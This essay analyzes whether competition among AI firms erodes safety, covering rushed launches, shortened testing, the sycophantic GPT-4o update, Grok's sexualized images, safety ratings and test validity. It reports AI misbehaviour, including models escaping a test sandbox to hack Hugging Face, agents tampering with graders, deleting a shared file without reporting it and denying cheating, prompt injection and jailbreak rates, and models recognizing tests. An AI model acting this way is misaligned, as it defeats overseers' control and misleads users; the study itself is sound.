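Microsoft announced its chatbot, built into the Bing search engine, on February 7, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today", according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Fortune (2023) reported that he said he hoped Google would respond and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

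Microsoft was planning its chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw OpenAI's newest model and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, the company moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, which had been one of its largest technology ethics groups, to other parts of the company. It laid off the rest in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. ChatGPT's release can't have caused the October breakup, which came a month earlier, but Microsoft's existing plans for AI might have.

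Microsoft also went ahead after OpenAI, its supplier, advised it not to rush an unfinished version of GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. A week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. It told him it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Neowin reported that Microsoft quickly limited the length and daily number of conversations, then later relaxed the limits.

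In March a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, argued for moving fast in an internal email. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at such a moment about things the company could fix later. When the industry moves to a new kind of technology, he wrote, whoever launches first wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and a lead of a few weeks can be enough.

He was largely right about Bing's strange conversations. The fault showed up within days, and Microsoft could limit it for everyone at once because it ran the chatbot on its own computers. But emotional attachment, one of the harms that Google's reviewers had feared, can build over months, and a company that waits for complaints may learn of it only after someone has been seriously hurt.

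Schillace's claim about the long-term winner held up less well. Google held 93% of the global search market when Bing's chatbot appeared, according to StatCounter figures quoted by Gruber (2023). Bing's chatbot opened to users about six weeks before Bard, but later that year Nadella described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Nevertheless, in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (October 2023), Meyer judged that the gamble seemed to be working out well for the company. Both assessments can be right, because Microsoft was also adding OpenAI's models to its office software and selling other businesses access to them. Moving early seems to have helped Microsoft sell AI without winning it the search market.

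### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic gave up more by waiting than Google did, since it had no search business to protect. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research and released it in March 2023. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had worried an earlier release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result, NDTV reported.

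Toner and her co-authors viewed the delay favorably in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper is about *costly signals*, statements or actions that are believable because the sender gives something up by making them. Any company can claim to care about safety, but one that doesn't care is unlikely to give up months of revenue to prove it. The paper classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, one that the sender bears in the future, and argued that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It judged OpenAI's signal, a detailed published account of GPT-4's risks, less successful because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

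The comparison angered Altman. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, which damaged their trust in him just as they were discussing whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

On a less favorable reading, Anthropic gave up a market without slowing anyone down. The Reuters account supports this, since it says that a rumor of Claude was enough to make OpenAI hurry. OpenAI's staff apparently knew that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that it meant to hold it back, so Anthropic's restraint couldn't reassure them. Anthropic explained its decision publicly only after ChatGPT was out. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, restraint spreads only if a firm can see that its rival has stopped.

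The delay may still have achieved something. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, Google's alarm might well have come then instead of in December. Amodei claims only that "probably the world gained a few months". That is plausible and compatible with the Reuters account, because a delay can postpone a race without making anyone more careful once it begins. But nobody can check the claim, and Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing it.

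Anthropic gave a more limited reason in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. So when the delay ended depended on what competitors had released, not on Claude reaching a particular level of safety. A company following this policy won't start a race but will join one once a competitor has started it.

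### Whether the early lead lasted

By October 2026, the three main chatbots had been competing for more than three and a half years. The table lists their release dates, Similarweb's figures for visits to generative AI websites, and Ramp's figures for the share of its US business clients that pay each chatbot's developer.

| Chatbot | Public release | Share of visits | Share of business clients |
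|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini, formerly Bard (Google) | March 2023 | 24.2% | No reliable figure |
| Claude (Anthropic) | March 2023 | 11.5% | 44.8% |

OpenAI had a head start of less than four months, and almost four years later it still has a large lead among consumers. But the lead isn't secure, because Claude's share of visits has grown fivefold in a year and the Gemini app has also passed a billion monthly users.

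Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among businesses. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic took about three years to catch up, and that the balance shifted in late 2025, after the company released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. In late 2024, Amodei had moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. By June 2026, Anthropic had filed for a public listing, a week before OpenAI, and DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) described it as the stronger candidate.

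Economists offer several reasons why an early lead might last. Choi and colleagues mention switching costs, which grow as an AI assistant learns a user's habits, and data feedback, in which data from users improves the product, which attracts more users. There is some evidence for data feedback. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in January 2023 that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of ratings from the public had given it an advantage. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time the company used feedback from its users.

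Such an advantage doesn't guarantee success. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and in 2024 Shazeer left to return to Google. BlenderBot launched even earlier than Character.AI. Although both came earlier, ChatGPT was the first chatbot that very large numbers of people wanted to use. Some of OpenAI's lead must come from the quality of the product and some from the fame that followed, and there is no good way to separate these from the effect of the head start.

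Google and Anthropic had advantages that most latecomers lack. Google could put Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, and Anthropic raised billions of dollars. A company with neither advantage might not have survived a delay of a few months.

A head start therefore seems to help a lot with consumers, less with businesses, and very little when it lasts only six weeks, as Bing's did. Nobody knew this in early 2023. Companies decide how much to test based on what they expect to lose by delaying, so an executive who believes Schillace's rule will cut precautions even if the rule is wrong.

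### Whether companies still shorten their tests

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hetzner reports that Leike had concluded managers would not give his team the resources they had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his public criticism, so he had a stake in how the two companies compared. But withholding promised resources from a safety team is still a cut in safety investment.

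That month, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

OpenAI has been accused of squeezing its tests of GPT-4o into one week, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had been given about six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into that work. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well make up for much of the lost time on faults that testers already know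 how to look for, but it is less likely to help them find the kind that took two months to discover in GPT-4.

Documentation also fell behind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its *model card*, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model and that the first release was experimental, the same word it had used for Bard. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying the model was not among its most advanced. Customers who start using a model before its card appears have to trust that the company tested it, though a late or missing card doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests.

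Anthropic tried restraint again in 2026, this time in public. On April 7 it published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it would not release the model broadly because it was too good at hacking. It gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defenses first, according to *The Deferral Trap*. About two months later it put Mythos on general sale with added safeguards.

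The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the quick reversal as a sign that the danger had never been that great, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement. The reversal alone doesn't prove him right, because a delay meant to give defenders time would also end once they had used it. The valuation is a stronger reason to doubt that the delay was a costly signal. Holding back Claude in 2022 brought Anthropic no publicity and probably lost it a market. If holding back Mythos made investors value the company more highly, a firm that cared only about money might have done the same.

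Most of the evidence since then concerns how often companies release models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters in 2026 that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI to follow soon, "and vice versa". According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

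Launches about two weeks apart don't reveal how long Google tested any of the four models, because companies can test several models at once and closely related models may share many of the same results. But at that rate, a rival that delays its launch by a month for more testing can expect Google to release one or two new models in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays that autumn, when they held back models over unauthorized behavior and hacking.

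## Whether customers punish AI firms for unsafe products

A company that delays a model to make it safer loses sales right away. It can win them back later if customers prefer careful companies or leave careless ones. Since 2025, several companies have had public safety failures or openly accepted a loss to keep their safeguards. In most of these cases, analysts tracked downloads, usage or market value afterward.

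### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The chatbot also fueled anger and urged people to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

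There is no sign that many customers left. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had 800 million by November, and 9to5Mac reported 900 million by late February 2026. Rapid growth could hide some losses, and because complaints were enough to make OpenAI withdraw the update quickly, people had little reason to cancel.

But the update had done well in OpenAI's tests with users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company gave several candidate versions to small groups of users before the release. People preferred the flattering version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version felt "off", but managers released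 it anyway. OpenAI later found that its training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged, and OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. Customers had quickly objected to absurd compliments, but people who believe what a chatbot tells them have no reason to complain.

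### Grok's growth during a scandal

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

A larger scandal began in late December, when X let any user ask Grok to alter photos already on the platform, according to LexisNexis' *How Grok pushed deepfake “nudification” mainstream* (2026). People used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. A researcher cited by Sherwood News found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized.

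Grok gained users despite the backlash over sexualized images. Its share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to data from the research firm Apptopia cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports a similar increase in Grok's share of daily chatbot app users, from 12% to 15.2%, also based on Apptopia data. Grok also climbed from 44th to 4th place in Apple's app store.

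An analyst quoted by Reuters thought Grok grew mainly because of promotion on X, which puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes it in some paid subscriptions. But X had promoted Grok before the scandal too. Reuters' figures imply that Grok gained about 1.1 percentage points a month between January and December 2025, and 3.8 points in the month of the scandal. Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. Some people may have installed Grok out of curiosity and others to make such images. The scandal didn't drive away enough users to stop Grok's growth.

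Investors didn't visibly object either. In February, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought because Musk controlled both companies.

The people in the pictures suffered most of the harm, and many of them had presumably never used Grok, so they had no subscription to cancel. X responded by limiting the image tool on its platform to paying users, and later stopped Grok's account there from producing such images. Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request.

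### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is an example of the opposite case, in which a company accepts a loss to keep its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. It lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the next day. Claude then became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

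*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. The table shows the change in the United States from Friday to Saturday, February 28.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users | −13% | +5% |
| Uninstalls | +295% | No figure |

The 295% increase in uninstalls attracted attention, but it doesn't measure how many people left. Part of the fall in daily users may be normal for a Saturday. By Sunday, ChatGPT's US audience was only 2% smaller than the week before, and its worldwide audience grew 3% on Monday.

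ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users. Customers who switch can therefore greatly reward a small company while barely punishing the large one they leave.

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute, entering the top ten of Apple's US app store on February 13, after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials about advertising in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also made switching easier by introducing a feature for importing memories from another assistant. According to Blacker, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, mostly because good alternatives had appeared.

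Even so, the dispute probably brought Claude many new users, given the timing. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, so some of them paid. It is unclear how many stayed. Claude's web traffic kept growing in 2026, but better products and more advertising could explain much of that.

The dispute is also weak evidence of demand for technical safety. People who left ChatGPT objected to OpenAI's choice of customer, and some may simply have disliked the Trump administration. The Defense Department was also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for keeping safeguards the department wanted removed.

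### When OpenAI's models broke out

The incident in July 2026 was much closer to the failures that worry safety researchers. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days.

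Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate damage was limited. An executive at Presidio, a large seller of business technology, told Alspach that the incident was "extremely scary", but there is no good measure of how many companies left OpenAI. Three months later, about 41% of the US businesses in Ramp's spending data were still paying OpenAI, though that figure doesn't show how many would have paid without the incident.

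Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A victim with fewer resources and less publicity would have been in an even weaker position.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It may have feared losing customers, but it also had reason to fear regulators, lawsuits and a second escape.

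The prospect of a slowdown worried investors more visibly than the hacking did. Markets around the world dipped in September after rivals supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Yet Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Anthropic was still expected to seek a $2 trillion valuation when it went public. A pause by the whole industry could hurt the economy in ways that one company's delay would not, so the dip doesn't prove that investors oppose safety. The fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's mistake in 2023 is similarly ambiguous. Neither event gives a company much reason to expect that investors will reward it for slowing down alone.

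### What business customers ask for

Businesses have more to lose than most individual users when a model leaks data or deletes files. The Menlo Ventures survey suggested that safety matters to them, but Menlo had a stake in Anthropic. A more independent source is the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. In it, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, summarized what leaders from finance, government and technology said at the council's 2026 meetings. They wanted AI that was reliable, secure, confidential and safe, partly to reassure their boards, regulators and clients. They also wanted it to be affordable.

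That supports Daniela Amodei's claim that businesses value safety. But executives' statements at a meeting are weaker evidence than their companies' purchases. Nguyen also wrote that many organizations were exploring open-weight models, mostly from China, even for important decisions. Olson reports that some American companies use these models to save money and to protect themselves from AI providers that might become competitors.

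A business can have good security reasons for choosing an open-weight model. If a bank runs one on its own computers, it doesn't have to send its clients' data to a provider. But Perrigo points out that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from such models. The bank's purchase may protect its clients while supporting a developer whose model makes other people less safe.

SpaceXAI's sales also suggest that businesses don't avoid a provider for long because of harm to outsiders. In October 2026, nine months after the worst of the image scandal, its share of Ramp's US clients was growing quickly. Some companies surely stayed away because of the scandal, but enough others bought, perhaps because they liked its prices or newer models.

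### When users prefer the riskier product

So far, customers have mostly not punished AI firms for harm that customers couldn't see or that fell on others. Some users also want the feature that causes the harm.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unacceptable. People who talked to the approving chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

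This experiment doesn't show how users would compare flattery with tactful honesty, because the alternative to flattery was a chatbot that condemns people, which a careful company wouldn't sell. Participants also only said they would return, which doesn't establish that they would.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to the demand for flattery. They gave 1,510 people tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some participants first discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to make them feel confident in their first inclination. The extra flattery made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. Participants could also choose whether to use the same chatbot again, knowing that the researchers would honor some choices. Those who had used the more flattering one were somewhat less likely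 to choose it again, although this result was only marginally significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more flattering. Flattery doesn't always distort decisions. Even the ordinary chatbot mostly supported people's inclinations, but its advice brought participants with opposite inclinations closer together.

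The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. In the first, the approving chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial chatbots do, and users preferred it to a disapproving one. In the second, users didn't want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already offered. If both results are right, competition won't make chatbots ever more flattering, but it gives companies little reason to reduce flattery below the usual level, which Cheng and colleagues found harmful in personal conflicts. OpenAI's test in April 2025 is a worrying exception, because real users returned more often to a version that flattered them more than usual.

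Taking away a warm chatbot can provoke a backlash from customers, as happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems, according to a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, but many users found it cold. Some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of the 1,482 protest posts it analyzed. Other users missed GPT-4o's creativity or objected to losing the choice, so the protest wasn't only a demand for an unsafe product.

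In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

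This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can work against a safety improvement. But OpenAI kept its new checks for users in distress, so the evidence doesn't show that it discarded the improvement. It eventually retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite more protests. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model daily (Fortune, 2026), so keeping them happy was worth much less than reversing a general loss of users.

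Companion apps had shown the same demand years earlier. Replika lets people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. The app ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, and some OpenAI employees worried about its effect on vulnerable people. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Replika kept operating. A supplier that leaves such a market can protect its reputation, but customers can still find an AI companion elsewhere.

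### Why better information may not help

Crash ratings worked because most car buyers wanted safer cars and the ratings helped them recognize one. Better information has a different effect when buyers dislike the precaution. Many participants in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) already believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable in order to keep them engaged. Some disliked this, but one said they got such answers because "I prefer significant affirmation".

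In the earlier example, a firm was deciding whether to make a safety investment that would attract 5% of buyers if they could see the improvement. To see how the incentive changes, suppose instead that the investment would drive 5% of buyers away, as making a chatbot less affectionate might. The table shows the firm's gain or loss in millions of dollars, with the other figures unchanged.

| Share of these buyers who can see the change | Buyers want the precaution | Buyers dislike the precaution |
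|---|---|---|
| 20% | −11 | −31 |
| 80% | +19 | −61 |
| 100% | +29 | −71 |

When buyers dislike the precaution, better information makes the loss larger, because more of them know to switch to a rival.

A fully informed user might reasonably prefer the warmer chatbot, since most people who enjoy it come to no harm. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, though not all of them became ill because of ChatGPT. A company that designs its product for the marginal buyer will give little weight to such a small share of its users, unless the harm costs it money in some other way.

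A company that judges success by how often people return may see the users at greatest risk as its best customers. In a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more.

### What lawsuits and regulators add

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that its other customers ignore. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. It had also begun to search conversations for signs of self-harm and to alert parents if their children seemed to be in danger. Some of this work started before the Raine suit, so the lawsuits don't explain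 all of it.

While Grok was still gaining users, the clearest consequences for xAI were legal. The mother of one of Musk's children sued the company over sexualized images generated by Grok, 9to5Mac reported. French authorities searched X's offices in Paris on February 3, 2026, as part of a criminal investigation, according to Lawfare. Britain, India and Malaysia also opened investigations.

In the United States, the FTC can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes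 to its models' design, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC's investigation can help where customer pressure is weak, because the agency can demand internal records that no customer could see and can act even if the product is popular. However, a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC may never impose a penalty.

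When customers dislike a precaution, damages alone may still be too low to make a firm take it. In the example with full visibility, the firm loses $50 million by driving buyers away, $20 million through delay and $5 million in direct costs, so it would take the precaution only if it expected to save at least $75 million in damages. The precaution prevents only $40 million of expected harm, so the firm would refuse even if it had to pay for all of that harm.

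A requirement that applies to every firm would change this calculation, because buyers who disliked the precaution could no longer avoid it by switching. If both firms in the example took the precaution, neither would lose customers to the other or fall behind, and each would be only $1 million worse off. But an order against a single company wouldn't solve the problem, because its users could move to a rival with a more flattering chatbot.

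## Whether tests of AI measure safety or skill at the test

A regulator that orders every firm to take a precaution has to check which firms took it, and so does a buyer who wants a safer model. Crash ratings made this easy for car buyers. Several organizations now rate AI companies or their models, but a high score is useful only if firms have to become safer to earn it.

### What the public ratings measure

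Outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows some grades from the July edition. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping very capable AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
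|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |

All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. A company can raise its overall grade by publishing more, without changing how it builds its models. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it has a strong reason to gain the missing 0.02 points wherever that is easiest.

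The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, and a large gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, pays for much of its work. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, so it has an interest in finding that companies fall short. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the institute's grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A buyer such as a hospital couldn't use them to choose between two models from the same company.

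The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 only on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave IBM 95 points, and gave 14 each to xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. A buyer can use the index to see what a developer keeps secret, but a developer that fully documented a dangerous model would still score well.

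Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the closest of the three to a crash test. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched it on December 1, 2026, with 17 tests and reports on 78 models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan runs each version five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

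| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The difference between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to an unlucky choice of tasks.

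Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch report. But it also sells pre-release testing to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and OpenAI's model came first. There is no sign that this influenced the result. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop a separate set of 12 tests, and Nvidia's own model still got the worst score on one of the tracker's tests. But outsiders can't rule out influence by repeating the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

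A company that wants to buy an agent can look up the exact model in the tracker, which makes it the most useful of the three ratings. But its rates are per attempt, so they understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chances may differ.

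### Training for the test

Teachers under pressure to raise exam results may drill students on old exam questions, and AI developers can similarly train models on published tests. Developers can also do this by accident, because test questions and answers end up in the text they collect from the internet.

Models also find shortcuts during the test itself. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, searched the logs of its agent tests and found that some models had come across leaked solutions or tricked the grading program. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a set of hacking tests broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute had not told any of them to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the records probably missed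 some cases.

Cheating can distort a test in either direction. A model that finds the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, while one that tricks the grader of a safety test looks safer than it is. Cheating is also a fault in the model, so a test that detects it has measured something useful.

Another weakness of fixed tests is that real attackers don't stick to them. Zou (2025) argued in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with a set list of attacks create a false sense of security. He reported on a public competition in which people tried to make 50 agents from 10 developers break their rules. They succeeded against every agent, on average about once in every 25 conversations. Zou has a commercial interest in this result because he co-founded Gray Swan, which ran the competition and sells this kind of testing, but the 60,000 recorded violations are hard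 to dismiss.

### When a better score only means a more capable model

A safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safetywashing*. They combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score for each model, then checked how well those scores predicted their results on tests that researchers had presented as measures of safety.

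Models' general capability predicted their results well on several safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, but poorly on a test of social bias. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues called the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

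Suppose a rating is the average of two scores out of 100, one for a model's capability and one for its developer's work on safety. A developer with 90 for capability and 40 for safety work gets 65, while a more careful rival with 50 and 70 gets 60. Buyers who trust the rating will choose the less careful developer. The rival already wanted to make its model more capable, and doing so is also the fastest way for it to catch up in the rating.

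A buyer may reasonably not care why a model scores well. A model that makes up fewer facts because it can recall more real ones is still safer to rely on. But nobody can tell from a rating like this whether competition has increased safety investment.

Gray Swan's newer results suggest that capability explains only part of the differences between current models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both make very capable models, hold the top seven places in the cheating test. If capability alone decided the scores, the same models should also lead the other tests. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in a test of *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA reports that attackers got through to them within 15 different attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's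 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Developers seem to have worked on different problems, so at least some of the scores may reflect deliberate effort.

### Models that recognize a test

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. An AI model can learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models often consider whether they are being tested.

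An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

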